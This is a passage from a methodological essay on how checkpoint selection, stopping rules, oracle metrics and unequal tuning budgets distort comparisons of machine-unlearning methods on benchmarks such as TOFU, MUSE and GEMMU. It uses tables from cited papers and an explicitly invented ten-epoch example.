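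where $A_r$ and $A_f$ are accuracies on the retained and forgotten classes and "gold" marks the retrained model. They measured these accuracies on the test images that also supplied the results, and they list this among their limitations. Their selection therefore had two separate problems, an oracle metric and leaked test data.

On TOFU, *Revisiting the Past* makes its selections on validation questions, but its selection score still requires the retrained model's answers, which a user would not have. The score is a weighted geometric mean of five measures. One of the measures with double weight is the share of forget-set questions on which a judge, GPT-4o, finds the unlearned model's answer closer to the retrained model's answer than to the true answer or to several false ones.

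The oracle helps less when the retrained model's results are easy to guess. Muizz and colleagues tried a selection rule that needs no retrained model, and it picked the same configuration as the oracle in eight of nine combinations of method and data set. This is not surprising when the task is to forget a whole class. A classifier that never saw a class gets zero percent on it, and its accuracy on the other classes was within about half a point of the original model's, so the developer knows the target in advance. The agreement may not carry over to TOFU, where nobody can say without retraining how often a model would correctly answer a question about an unseen author by chance or from general knowledge.

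The retrained model is also an imperfect standard, since another random seed would produce a slightly different one. A rule that rewards a very close match to a single retrained model therefore partly rewards matching the random variation in that training run. Khan and colleagues use a model trained only on the retained data as their reference but state that it is not a gold-standard oracle.

Oracle selection can be useful when only the competing method benefits from it. Muizz and colleagues claim that UnAct works with very few images of the forgotten class and that SSD does not. With five images, UnAct's distances on three data sets were 0.21, 0.77 and 1.37. They then reselected SSD's threshold using the retrained model, within the range SSD's inventors reported, and its distances were still 87.5, 64.6 and 46.1. Because SSD did worse even with this advantage, the result strengthens their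 conclusion, whereas giving the advantage only to UnAct would have made the comparison worthless.

### When the tuning metric is not the ranking metric

Dorna and colleagues used a retrained model to rank unlearning methods but not to tune them. They tuned on the harmonic mean of two scores, one for forgetting and one for utility, which covers general ability. They call the forgetting score memorization, although it is higher when the model knows less. The main ranking adds a privacy score, which measures how closely the model matches a retrained one under four membership-inference attacks. These attacks are used to infer whether a text was in the training data. The order of the methods changes in an appendix that ranks the same models without the privacy score.

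| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Without privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.87 (1st) | 0.009 (8th) |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.76 (2nd) | 0.15 (4th, tied) |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.71 (3rd) | 0.14 (7th) |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.69 (4th) | 0.15 (4th, tied) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 (5th) | 0.52 (2nd) |
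| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.49 (6th) | 0.53 (1st) |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.40 (7th) | 0.42 (3rd) |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.14 (8th) | 0.15 (4th, tied) |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

(AltPO trains the model to give plausible invented answers, the two Idk methods train it to say that it does not know, and UNDIAL trains it on its own outputs after lowering the score of the unwanted words.)

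GradDiff drops from first to last, and SimNPO rises from sixth to first. GradDiff falls so far because the total is a harmonic mean. When one of three scores is close to zero, their harmonic mean is about three times that score, whatever the other two are. GradDiff's privacy score of 0.003 therefore gives it a total of about 0.009.

The retrained model's 0.47 in the column without privacy is calculated from its forgetting and utility scores. The appendix prints 0.58 there, which is its score with privacy included. The retrained model is the ideal, but it would rank below six of the eight methods on the metric that guided the tuning, because it can still guess some forget-set answers and the metric penalizes that. The search therefore pushed every method to forget more than the retrained model does, as far as the method's utility score allowed.

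This pressure did not affect all methods equally. Suppose GradDiff's sweep had included another candidate, with 0.35 for forgetting, 0.95 for utility and 0.60 for privacy. Its tuning score would have been 0.51, so the rule would have rejected it in favour of the candidate with 0.87, even though it would have scored 0.54 in the main ranking and beaten SimNPO. SimNPO faced less risk of this kind. If its sweep had included a candidate with 0.60 for forgetting and 0.90 for utility, the rule would have selected it. The rule selected one with 0.32 for forgetting, so the sweep evidently contained no candidate that forgot much more without losing too much utility. The retrained model's forgetting score is also almost exactly 0.32, so SimNPO may rank first partly because its candidates could not overshoot that score.

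GradDiff may have had no such candidate, and it may destroy privacy whenever it forgets at all. We can't tell from the two tables because they show only one model per method. Dorna and colleagues have released the unlearned checkpoints, so someone could check by scoring the discarded ones for privacy. Until then, the main ranking supports only the conclusion that SimNPO did best among models tuned for forgetting and utility alone.

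They leave open whether the metrics for choosing a model must differ from those on the leaderboard. The arithmetic of selection suggests that the questions should differ instead. If a team tunes and ranks on the same metric but uses separate questions, it can tune every method for the metric used in the ranking, and luck in the selection does not inflate the reported scores. If it tunes and ranks on different metrics, it tunes some methods for the wrong goal. This also does not reliably remove the effect of luck, since two metrics computed on the same answers tend to have correlated errors.

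A measure that nobody tuned for is still worth reporting. Muizz and colleagues tested a trivial edit that forces the classifier's output for the unwanted class to zero. Its distances from retraining were 0.09, 0.25 and 0.33, as good as any real method's. But a simple classifier trained on the network's internal features could still recognize the class almost perfectly, as it could after every method they tested. A search that optimized only $\Delta$ could not have revealed this. An untuned measure works well as a check on all the methods, but a ranking based on it would have the same defect as the one that placed GradDiff last.

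The usual privacy scores are hard to use for tuning because they require a retrained model. One option is to tune and rank without these scores and report them separately. Another is to use a privacy measure that a developer can compute without retraining. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) proposes one, a test that splits a set of examples into halves and measures how strongly the halves depend on each other. If such a test proves reliable, developers could include privacy in tuning.

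### The same dispute in domain generalization

Researchers in domain generalization faced a similar problem some years earlier. They train a model on data from several domains, such as photographs and paintings, and want it to work on a new one, such as cartoons. By definition they have no data from the new domain, so they lack a validation set that resembles the test set. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) observed that many papers did not explain how they chose their settings and so may have used the test data. They built a testbed, DomainBed, and compared nine algorithms on seven image data sets under three selection rules.

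Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing a model. The first sets aside 20 percent of each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on that data. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and averages the accuracy on the omitted domains. The third is an oracle, which chooses on a validation set from the test domain. They did not consider the oracle a valid way to benchmark, and they limited it to 20 evaluations on the test domain per algorithm, one for the final checkpoint of each configuration. They also repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, including new configurations, so that the error bars would reflect luck in the search.

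Ordinary training on all the domains together averaged 67.0 percent under the first rule, 63.8 under the second and 68.9 with the oracle. Under each rule, no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point. The algorithms' ranking still depended on the rule. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which is meant to make models ignore cues that hold only in some domains, came eighth of nine under the first rule and second with the oracle.

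Most of that change came from one data set, Colored MNIST, where the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label in the training domains but misleads in the test domain. Ordinary training scored 52.0 percent and IRM 51.8 under the first rule, compared with 58.5 and 70.2 with the oracle. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes failures of this kind to validation data from the training domains, which contain the same false cue and so favour models that rely on it. IRM could produce models that ignored colour, but the first rule did not select them. GradDiff may have had the same problem in the ranking with privacy.

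Oracle selection is not necessarily fairer, though. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) advises against using it to compare algorithms, because those with more settings and training tricks have more freedom to fit the test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses validation on the training domains to avoid leaks, but adds that this may not be the best guide either, because validation and test performance do not always agree.

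Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that researchers label oracle results as such and limit access to the test domain. They also consider an algorithm incomplete until whoever proposes it specifies how to choose its settings. The restriction on test-domain data does not transfer fully to unlearning, because the developer holds the forget set and may tune on it, but the other recommendations do. By their standard, an unlearning method is incomplete until its inventors explain how someone with a forget set, some retained data and no retrained model should choose the learning rate, the loss weights and the stopping point.

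## Choosing when to stop a run

The stopping point is the easiest setting to change after a run has finished. A team that saved a checkpoint after every epoch can change it by evaluating a different checkpoint, while changing the learning rate or a loss weight requires another run.

### One run, ten possible results

Suppose a team trains a model for ten epochs to forget a group of invented authors. The team tests every checkpoint on the 100 open-ended forget questions and the much larger set of retain questions that its paper will use. The original model answers 90 percent of each kind correctly. The retrained model correctly answers 22 percent of the forget questions and 88 percent of the retain questions. The "fresh" column gives the accuracy each checkpoint would have on an unlimited supply of new forget questions.

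| Epoch | Forget, test | Forget, fresh | Retain | Retain minus forget, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 84 | 89 | 6 |
| 2 | 72 | 70 | 87 | 15 |
| 3 | 50 | 52 | 84 | 34 |
| 4 | 41 | 38 | 80 | 39 |
| 5 | 25 | 28 | 76 | 51 |
| 6 | 26 | 23 | 71 | 45 |
| 7 | 17 | 18 | 65 | 48 |
| 8 | 15 | 14 | 58 | 43 |
| 9 | 8 | 10 | 50 | 42 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 41 | 33 |

If the team reports the last epoch, epoch 10, the forget score is 8 and the retain score is 41. If it requires a retain score of at least 80, the same run gives 41 and 80. If it picks the epoch with the largest difference between the retain and forget scores, it reports epoch 5, with 25 and 76. Suppose a baseline scores 22 and 68, a difference of 46. By this measure, the new method is 13 points worse than the baseline at epoch 10 and 5 points better at epoch 5.

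The team used the test forget metric to choose epoch 5, which is selection leakage. That checkpoint scores 28 on fresh questions, compared with 25 on the test. By chance, epoch 6 looked slightly worse on the test, so the team passed over it even though it had forgotten more. The bias is only 3 points, partly because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other.

The choice of epoch affects the combined score much more than luck does. On fresh questions, epoch 5 still beats epoch 10 by 14 points. A validation split would correct the 3 points due to luck, but a team that stopped its own method at the best epoch and the baseline at the last would keep most of its advantage.

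Real runs can also fail in a way that neither score measures. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, tracked forget and retain scores over ten epochs on TOFU, and also tested prompts that contained both kinds of question. One method, which trains the model towards uniform guessing on the forget set, scored 0.72 for utility and 0.97 for forgetting when the questions were asked separately, so a stopping rule based on those scores would accept the model. In mixed prompts, however, its score on the retain questions was only 0.04 higher than on the forget questions, where a difference of 1 would be perfect separation.

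### Metrics that are best at a match

Forget accuracy usually keeps falling as a run continues, but a metric of closeness to the retrained model improves until the two models match and then gets worse. In the invented run, forget accuracy on fresh questions drops from 23 to 18 between epochs 6 and 7, passing the retrained model's 22. Any method whose forget accuracy starts above the retrained model's and ends below it must cross that value at some point.

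If neighbouring checkpoints around the crossing differ by $d$ points, the nearer one is at most $d/2$ points from the target. Here $d$ is 5, so one of the two is within 2.5 points. If the team saved ten checkpoints per epoch, $d$ would be about 0.5 and the smallest gap at most about 0.25. The score would then be nearly perfect because the team saved more checkpoints, even though the method hadn't improved.

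MUSE's privacy metric has this shape. Lee and colleagues define it as

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}},$$

where AUC measures how well an attack separates forgotten passages from passages the model never saw. They express it as a percentage and treat values between −5 and 5 as a success. The model that had learned the news articles started at −99.8. GradDiff was at 108.1 in its reported checkpoint and NPO with the same retain term was at 105.8. Both therefore crossed zero on the way, and a team free to choose among closely spaced checkpoints could probably have reported either as almost perfectly private.

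A ruined model can also score well on PrivLeak. Of the eight methods, plain gradient ascent had the PrivLeak closest to zero, at 5.2, but it scored zero on both the forget and the retain questions. The retrained model's AUC was 0.47, so a PrivLeak of 5.2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.49, or roughly chance. If a model predicts all text equally badly, the attack can't separate the forget set from unseen text.

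A stricter test requires one checkpoint to match the retrained model on several measures at once. Gradient ascent fails this test on the forget questions, where the retrained model scored 33.1. If a method's scores only pass through the retrained model's values during training, they will usually do so at different epochs for different measures.

### Fixed lengths and limits on retain-set damage

The simplest rule is to fix the number of epochs in advance and report the last checkpoint. This needs no extra data and leaks no test information, provided the number was not chosen using earlier tests on the same benchmark. But it fails because runs progress at different speeds. Chew and colleagues applied NPO with identical settings to real facts from a model's original training and to invented facts added by fine-tuning. Accuracy fell sharply within one epoch on the invented facts, but much more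 slowly on the real ones. A number of epochs that works for TOFU's invented authors may therefore be too small for the hazardous knowledge in WMDP.

The random seed also changes the result of a fixed-length run. In *H2DF*, Yao (2026) ran gradient ascent and GradDiff for 500 steps on TOFU with three seeds each. The standard deviation of the retain loss across seeds was 0.190 for gradient ascent and 0.051 for GradDiff. The same number of steps can therefore damage one gradient-ascent model much more than another.

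On MUSE, Lee and colleagues stopped each run at the first epoch where the model's knowledge of the retain set fell below the retrained model's. If that never happened, they took the checkpoint from epoch 10. They applied the same rule to all eight methods. Two of the methods have no unlearning epochs, so for those they used the rule to set a multiplier that controls the strength of unlearning.

This is oracle selection because it needs a retrained model. It also uses the retain score that the results table reports. But it does not use the forget scores, so luck on the forget questions cannot influence the choice of epoch.

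The threshold can be too close to the model's retain score before unlearning. On the news data, the retrained model scored 55.0 on the retain questions and the model before unlearning scored 55.2. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) reports 54.9 for that starting model, and Yao reports 54.1. With either figure, the model would have failed the same threshold before unlearning began. In the invented run, where the retrained model's retain score is 88, the rule stops at epoch 2 with a forget score of 72.

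An epoch can also be too long between tests. The news forget set has 0.8 million tokens and each training step processes about 65,500, so an epoch takes about 12 steps. By the first test, at the end of the first epoch, gradient ascent had already reduced the retain score from 55.2 to zero, and the rule stopped the run. Testing after every step might have found a usable model, so the zero in the results table partly reflects how rarely the experimenters tested.

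### Rewinding to an estimated target

Kurmanji and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, estimate the right amount of forgetting without retraining. Their method, SCRUB, trains the model to disagree with a frozen copy of the original on the forget set and to agree with it on the retain set. An optional rewinding step then chooses the checkpoint:

1. Save a checkpoint after every epoch of a run that forgets strongly.
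2. Measure the final model's error on held-out examples that resemble the forget set but were never in the training data.
3. Go back to the checkpoint whose forget-set error is closest to that figure.

The rule picks a checkpoint by comparing the forget-set error with the held-out error, which approximates how often a model would fail on such examples if it had never seen them. The held-out set must therefore closely resemble the forget set, and such a set is easier to find for photographs of cats than for facts about one person. If a paper then reports how close the forget error is to the retrained model's, it is reporting what the rule tried to optimize, although a real user could also estimate that target.

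Rewinding takes its estimate from the final model, which may be badly damaged. Suppose the model at epoch 10 of the invented run answers 15 percent of comparable unseen questions correctly, while a healthy retrained model answers 22 percent. Rewinding then selects epoch 8, which has a retain score of 58, although epoch 6 has a retain score of 71 and matches the retrained model better on fresh questions. The run must also continue past the target, or there will be no suitable checkpoint to return to.

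### Thresholds on the forgotten examples

In *Learn while Unlearn*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) decide separately for each passage when to stop unlearning it. Each of their runs removes 128 memorized passages. After every epoch, they prompt the model with the opening of each passage and compare its continuation with the original. They drop a passage from later epochs if BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, is below 0.3 and BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, is below 0.01. This avoids further damage from continuing to unlearn text the model no longer reproduces.

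Tang and colleagues count the whole set as forgotten when the average extraction likelihood, based on overlap in ten-token sequences, is below 4.99 percent and the model correctly predicts fewer than 59.94 percent of the next tokens on average. This rule needs only the forget set, but both stopping metrics also appear in the results table. The table includes BERTScore as well, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the two stopping metrics are unsuitable as the only evaluation. An average can also hide failures, since six of 128 passages could remain fully extractable while the average extraction likelihood was only 4.7 percent. However, the separate thresholds for individual passages would keep those six in training.

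One of their experiments shows the advantage over a fixed run length. When they varied the learning rate by a factor of 20, the average run length ranged from 8.4 to 131.8 epochs, but the final extraction likelihood ranged only from 3.7 to 4.9 percent. If every run had stopped at 14 epochs, the slowest would have completed only about a tenth of the training it needed.

For MUSE's news data, Yao sets a lower target for the prediction loss on each forget-set passage before unlearning, equal to the original model's median loss on comparable passages outside its training data. After training, Yao evaluates the saved checkpoints on a fixed set of 200 validation examples and selects the one where the share of forget passages with losses below their targets is closest to half. The paper calls this a practical heuristic, but it has some logic, because about half of unseen passages would have losses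 below such a median.

The rule needs comparable unseen text and a validation set, but no retrained model or benchmark score. Yao fixed the criterion before the full evaluation, which prevented Yao from choosing a checkpoint directly by the reported metrics. In the main run, 57.5 percent of passages were below target at step 40 and 28 percent at step 50, so the rule gave step 40.

A rule that selects the checkpoint closest to the target always returns one, even when none is close. With another seed, 93 percent of passages were still below target at step 50, the end of the run, and the rule selected that checkpoint. The rule should include a maximum distance from the target, beyond which it reports failure or continues training.

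Reaching the target did not make the text private either. At the chosen checkpoint in the main run, PrivLeak was −96.5, hardly better than the original model's −99.8. This is probably because unlearning also raised the loss on other text, while the targets stayed at the original model's level. The forgotten passages can therefore reach their targets and still have noticeably lower losses than unseen passages under the new model.

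Di Gennaro and colleagues check a condition during training, so they do not have to choose among saved checkpoints afterwards. Their method, MASC, compares each original token in a forget-set passage with the model's $k$ strongest alternatives. Let $q_t$ be the original token's share of the probability within this small group. At intervals, MASC draws 8 to 16 forget-set examples and stops the run when

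$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x,y)\in P}\frac{1}{T_y}\sum_{t=1}^{T_y}\mathbf{1}\{q_t>\rho\}\leq\alpha,$$

where $P$ is the small set of examples, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its original continuation and $T_y$ is the number of tokens in it. The left side is the average share of tokens that still dominate their alternatives. On TOFU, $\rho$ is 0.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.475, so training can stop while the original token still dominates at almost half the positions. That is less lenient than it sounds. If a 40-token answer just meets the condition, at least 21 of its tokens have a probability of 0.7 or less, and the chance of reproducing the whole answer exactly is at most $0.7^{21}$, or about 0.06 percent. This bound does not cover a correct answer in other words.

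MASC's rule needs no retrained model, retain questions or benchmark scores. Its weak point is the tolerance $\alpha$, which is 0.475 on TOFU, 0.55 on the news data and 0.10 on the Harry Potter data. Choosing these values by comparing benchmark scores would bring leakage back. A consistent stopping time also does not guarantee a consistent result. On TOFU, the five runs stopped after an average of 80.4 steps, with a standard deviation of 6.5. Their scores for how little the model's answers overlapped with the originals averaged 0.629, with a standard deviation of 0.142. No baseline had a standard deviation above 0.029 on this score.

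### A separate epoch for each subset

For their GEMMU benchmark, Chew and colleagues chose a separate stopping epoch for each group of concepts based on the retain-minus-forget score on the training examples, so the choice leaks no test scores. The same method can therefore stop at different epochs for people and fruits. They applied the rule to every method that trains in epochs.

Choosing a separate epoch for each group is reasonable, because a real user with one forget set could do the same. But a method's average in the results table then combines results from several stopping points, so a reader who wants to reproduce it would have to use the same rule for choosing epochs rather than a single number of epochs.

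Because the rule relies on training scores, it can favour a checkpoint that has overfitted. It also cannot help when every run is too short. On the fruits, Chew and colleagues tried four learning rates for a method that trains the model to say it does not know, and three of them left forget accuracy essentially unchanged after all eight epochs.

### Does the stopping rule belong to the method?

A team could argue that its stopping rule is part of its method, so the baselines need not use it. MASC best supports this argument because its loss directly reduces the quantity that its rule measures. Di Gennaro and colleagues tracked that quantity for GradDiff and SimNPO over the same amount of forget-set training, and it stayed close to its starting value. Neither method would have stopped early under MASC's rule, so applying the rule to them would have achieved little. In addition, anyone who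 adopts MASC will use it with its rule, so the results should describe the two together.

The argument only works for a rule that a user can carry out. A rule that needs the retrained model, or the answers to the benchmark's test questions, is part of the experiment. The team must also fix the rule's constants without using the reported scores. If both conditions are met, the team can fairly compare its method together with its rule against a baseline that has a sensible rule of its own, but it cannot attribute the whole difference to its new loss.

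In Yao's results, the stopping rule could account for much of the difference between two methods. On the news data, H2DF had a retain loss of 1.67 and gradient ascent had 2.02, a difference of 0.35. Yao reports the chosen steps for H2DF but not for the baselines, and doesn't say whether the baselines' steps were selected the same way. On the validation examples, H2DF's retain loss rose from 1.60 at step 40 to 1.85 at step 50, an increase of 0.25. If gradient ascent ran to step 50, about 70 percent of H2DF's advantage could come from stopping ten steps earlier. This is only a rough estimate because the two comparisons use different examples.

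Speed comparisons have the same problem. On TOFU, MASC took 88 seconds and SimNPO took 542, but SimNPO followed a fixed schedule. Di Gennaro and colleagues gave the baselines some advantages by leaving out the time needed to choose a checkpoint and by timing only the recommended number of epochs, even when a baseline needed more to reproduce its published scores. But they did not test whether SimNPO had a comparable checkpoint earlier in its run. The result supports the claim that MASC is faster than the usual way of running SimNPO, but does not show how much of the speedup comes from MASC's loss function.

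Many rules are easier to share across methods. Rewinding works with any method that saves checkpoints, and Yao's selection and the thresholds of Tang and colleagues can be calculated for any language model. However, a shared rule may replace one that a baseline's inventors designed for their method. Chew and colleagues, for example, chose SCRUB's epochs with their common score.

The best solution is to report two comparisons, one in which each method uses its own stopping rule and one in which all methods use the same rule. If the ranking is the same in both, it doesn't matter whether the stopping rule counts as part of the method. If the ranking changes, the stopping rule is one of the reasons for the result. The second comparison takes little extra work if the team has kept its checkpoints, because it requires more testing but no more training.

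### Signs in a results table

Using a different epoch for every row of a results table is suspicious unless the paper gives a rule for choosing them. If it does, different epochs are normal, and readers can check them against the rule.

The epochs that Lee and colleagues list for MUSE are hard to reconcile with their rule. On the news data, three methods have a checkpoint from epoch 10, with retain scores of 44.8, 40.5 and 45.4. Under the rule, each must have stayed at 55.0 or above for nine epochs and then lost 10 to 15 points in the tenth. On the Harry Potter data, the model started at 66.9, already below the retrained model's 74.5, so a run should have stopped at epoch 1 unless unlearning first raised the score by nearly 8 points. Four methods stopped there, but two with a KL penalty ran to epochs 4 and 5 and ended at 44.6 and 37.2. I see no sign that the team chose epochs by their forget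 scores. They may have measured retention differently during training, but the published rule does not seem to be the full procedure.

The table by Tang and colleagues gives the average number of epochs over five runs for each method and model size. Their own method averages 21.4, 29.2 and 32.6 epochs, and KUMPR, a form of gradient ascent, averages 3.2, 2.0 and 6.6. Fractional averages would be expected if each run stopped when it met a threshold. For the other three unlearning baselines, all nine averages are whole numbers, such as 79.0, 14.0 and 7.0, which suggests that all five runs had a fixed length. Seven of those nine rows also miss at least one stated forgetting threshold. Apparently, not all the baselines had the same stopping rule as the new method.

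Other warning signs are a comparison between a new method's carefully chosen checkpoint and the baselines' final checkpoints, or a stopping constant that changes between data sets without explanation. A forget score just inside its stopping threshold is weak evidence of success, because the rule ends the run as soon as the score reaches the threshold. An almost exact match with the retrained model is suspicious if it appears on only one metric.

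The scores at the checkpoints just before and after the chosen one are the most useful extra information. If a method leads at all three checkpoints, the exact stopping point probably did not decide the ranking. In the invented run, the new method leads the baseline by 5 points on the test questions at epoch 5, but trails by 7 at epoch 4 and by 1 at epoch 6.

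## Giving every method the same tuning effort

Tuning anything other than the stopping point requires new training runs. These take a lot of compute, so teams limit them and usually give more to the method they invented. In the Fade example, the split was 40 configurations to one. Published comparisons rarely look this uneven, partly because the count of runs leaves out much of the extra effort.

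### How the effort becomes unequal

Researchers often run baselines at their published settings, which suited a different model and different data. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) tuned GradDiff separately for two benchmarks. The resulting learning rate was $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$ on TOFU and $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ on RWKU, where a different model has to forget real public figures. Using the TOFU value on RWKU would have made the learning rate about 16 times larger than the tuned one.

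Sharing one configuration across all methods can be less fair than it looks, because the same learning rate can be far too small for one loss and far too large for another. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, no single rate would have suited both gradient ascent and IDK, which trains the model to answer that it does not know. When Chew and colleagues tuned each method separately, the chosen rates ranged from $10^{-6}$ for gradient ascent to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for IDK.

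A team can tune every method and still search narrower ranges for the baselines. Yüce and colleagues propose ATWU, which learns during the run which words of a forget-set answer carry the unwanted fact and concentrates the forgetting on them. They searched ATWU's exponent $\beta$ between 1 and 10 and the learning rate of its word-scoring part over a 50-fold range, but they searched SimNPO's $\beta$ only between 2 and 3. That narrow range may be sensible, since they based most of the baselines' ranges on earlier work, but 50 trials inside it can't show whether SimNPO would do better outside it.

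Sometimes the baseline is a weaker version of the method. *Unlearning as multi-task optimization* (Bu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines NPO with a forget term and no retain term, and its NPO baseline on the language model Phi-1.5 ended with a utility of zero. Yüce and colleagues used NPO with a retain term, and Llama-3.1-8B lost only 5 percent of its retain-set score. The models differ, so the missing term may not explain the whole gap.

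The trials a team runs while developing its own method are the hardest to count. Yüce and colleagues report some of theirs, for their method ATWU, in an appendix. They score methods by the percentage reduction in forget-set performance minus the percentage loss on the retain set. In ablation runs from an earlier version of their code, the full method scored 66.6 on TOFU's 20-author forget set with Llama-3.2-1B. One of its penalties had a weight of 10 in those runs. The final version raises that weight to 15, differs in other ways, and scores 78.1. SatImp, a rival that weights words by a fixed formula, scores 60.7. About two thirds of ATWU's final lead over SatImp therefore appeared between the two versions, although each score comes from a single run and some of the change may be chance. Improving one's own method is ordinary research, but the official budget of 50 trials per method leaves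 that work out, and nobody revised SatImp in the same way.

ATWU's settings on TOFU are also all round numbers (0.50, 3.00, 7.00, 0.050 and a learning rate of $2.00 \times 10^{-5}$), while most competing methods have values such as 1.28 and $2.08 \times 10^{-5}$. On RWKU, ATWU's values look as unrounded as those of the other methods. This suggests that someone set the TOFU values by hand after earlier experiments.

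### A shared learning rate that decides the winner

To test how a shared configuration can affect a comparison, Chew and colleagues trained RMU and KL Min, the KL variant of GradDiff, on LLaVA-1.5-7B at the same learning rates and compared their retain-minus-forget scores on unseen test items. At $10^{-5}$, RMU won clearly and KL Min seemed to have no effect. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, KL Min won by a wide margin. Two benchmark teams that each fixed one of these learning rates in advance would have published opposite rankings, with no sign of a problem in either table.

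The separate searches later selected a rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for both methods. Averaged across the columns of the results table, KL Min scores 34.0 and RMU scores 17.9. So one of the two shared rates happened to rank the methods in the same order as the search did, but a team would have had to run the search to know which one.

Chew and colleagues reviewed eight earlier multimodal benchmarks. They class five as using one configuration for every method and two as tuning per method, while the eighth doesn't list its procedure. Where a paper didn't describe its procedure, they went by the released code. They are inconsistent about PEBench, which their introduction cites as an example of identical settings but their table lists as tuned per method.

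After the separate searches, two of the older methods did best. GradDiff came first on LLaVA and second on Qwen3-VL-8B, and SCRUB came fourth and first, respectively. MANU, a newer method that removes the neurons most involved in the forget set, had beaten GradDiff on the earlier benchmark MLLMU-Bench but came sixth and fifth here. These results don't establish that tuning caused the whole reversal, because GEMMU also replaced invented facts with real ones and scored the methods on unseen images, and nobody has tested those changes one at a time.

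MANU may also have had a smaller search. It prunes instead of training, so it has no epochs to choose from. Its four pruning ratios gave four candidates, compared with 32 for GradDiff and 48 for SCRUB.

### What happened when baselines got a proper search

RMU is the clearest case among language models. Yüce and colleagues note that an earlier comparison on TOFU ranked it below several NPO-type methods. After their own search, RMU scored 85.9 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 62.8 for SimNPO and 43.0 for NPO. They call it second only to ATWU, which scored 91.7. JensUn also scored higher than RMU, at 88.3, but it badly damaged the model's writing. A judge comparing the unlearned model's answers with the original model's gave JensUn a win rate of 11 percent, where 50 would mean no change.

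They attribute the difference to settings that earlier teams had not tuned: the learning rate, the layer at which RMU steers the model's activations, and the steering strength. Those teams had tuned the weights of the two loss terms. The explanation is plausible, but they did not rerun RMU with the old settings under their own metrics, so they haven't measured how much of its rise came from tuning. They also tested RMU on only one forget set and one model.

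Work on image classifiers had suggested the same thing two years earlier. *Deep Unlearn* criticized papers because they tended to run rival methods at default settings and compare new ones with only a few weak baselines. It tested 18 methods on nine combinations of data set and network. For each combination, it gave every method three searches of 100 trials, with each search starting from a model with different initial weights. It then applied the chosen settings to ten differently initialized models, which brought the total to 310 unlearned models per method and combination, or 50,220 in all.

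Fine-tuning on the retain set alone, one of the simplest methods, was in the top group for closeness to the retrained model's accuracy in eight of nine combinations, level with the best of the newer methods. It did less well against a membership-inference attack. Gradient ascent never reached the top group on either measure, even after 300 trials. On CIFAR-100, its retain accuracy was 34 percent. NG+, which adds ordinary training on the retain set and so works much like GradDiff, kept 89 percent, and the team recommends it as the baseline instead of gradient ascent.

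Gradient ascent still performed poorly after a generous search, so tuning may not make a weak method competitive. A paper whose method beats only gradient ascent has shown little, even if it tuned that baseline well. The study has no matching set of results at default settings, so we can't tell how many places in the ranking any method gained from the search.

The same thing happened in metric learning, where researchers train a network to place similar images close together. Papers often reported accuracies more than twice those of methods a decade older. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) gave every loss function the same network and 50 rounds of automated tuning, and found that progress over the years had been marginal.

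*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested claims that new optimizers (the algorithms that update a model's weights) train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. After tuning ten optimizers with equal care, Wen and colleagues found that the best ones were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models of 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

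### Runs, computing time or number of settings

To match tuning budgets, a team first has to decide what to count. Runs are the easiest to report and check, but some take much longer than others. In the CIFAR-100 results of *Deep Unlearn* with ResNet-18, gradient ascent at its chosen settings took about a fortieth as long as retraining, and the slowest method in the table took a third as long. With equal computing time, gradient ascent would have had 13 trials for each trial of the slowest method, or about 4,000 instead of 300. The extra trials would probably have changed little, since the expected gain from a search grows slowly after the first few dozen.

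Computing time matters more when a method does some of its tuning inside the run. Bu and colleagues propose NGDiff, which scales the retain and forget gradients to equal length before subtracting one from the other:

$$g = \frac{g_R}{\lVert g_R\rVert} - \frac{g_F}{\lVert g_F\rVert}.$$

Every ten steps it also resets its learning rate. It measures the retain loss slightly forward and backward along the next step's direction, fits a parabola through these two values and the current loss, and uses the step length at the parabola's lowest point. A method with a fixed learning rate needs several runs to find a good one. Counting runs would hide this difference, while counting hours would include the short time the extra measurements take.

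Tuning the same number of settings for every method is a poor idea. RMU needs a layer to steer, and Yüce and colleagues report that a badly chosen layer can change its score considerably. If only the learning rate and retain weight were tuned for every method, RMU would have to use a layer chosen for another model.

The number of settings is also ambiguous. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so doubling both the forget and retain weights changes the steps very little. A search over the learning rate and both weights therefore covers roughly two independent settings rather than three. For the same reason, tuning the loss weights cannot replace tuning the learning rate.

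The most practical rule is to give each method the same number of full-length runs and report the computing time. Those runs can vary whatever the method's inventors consider important. The number of saved checkpoints should also be the same across methods that have them.

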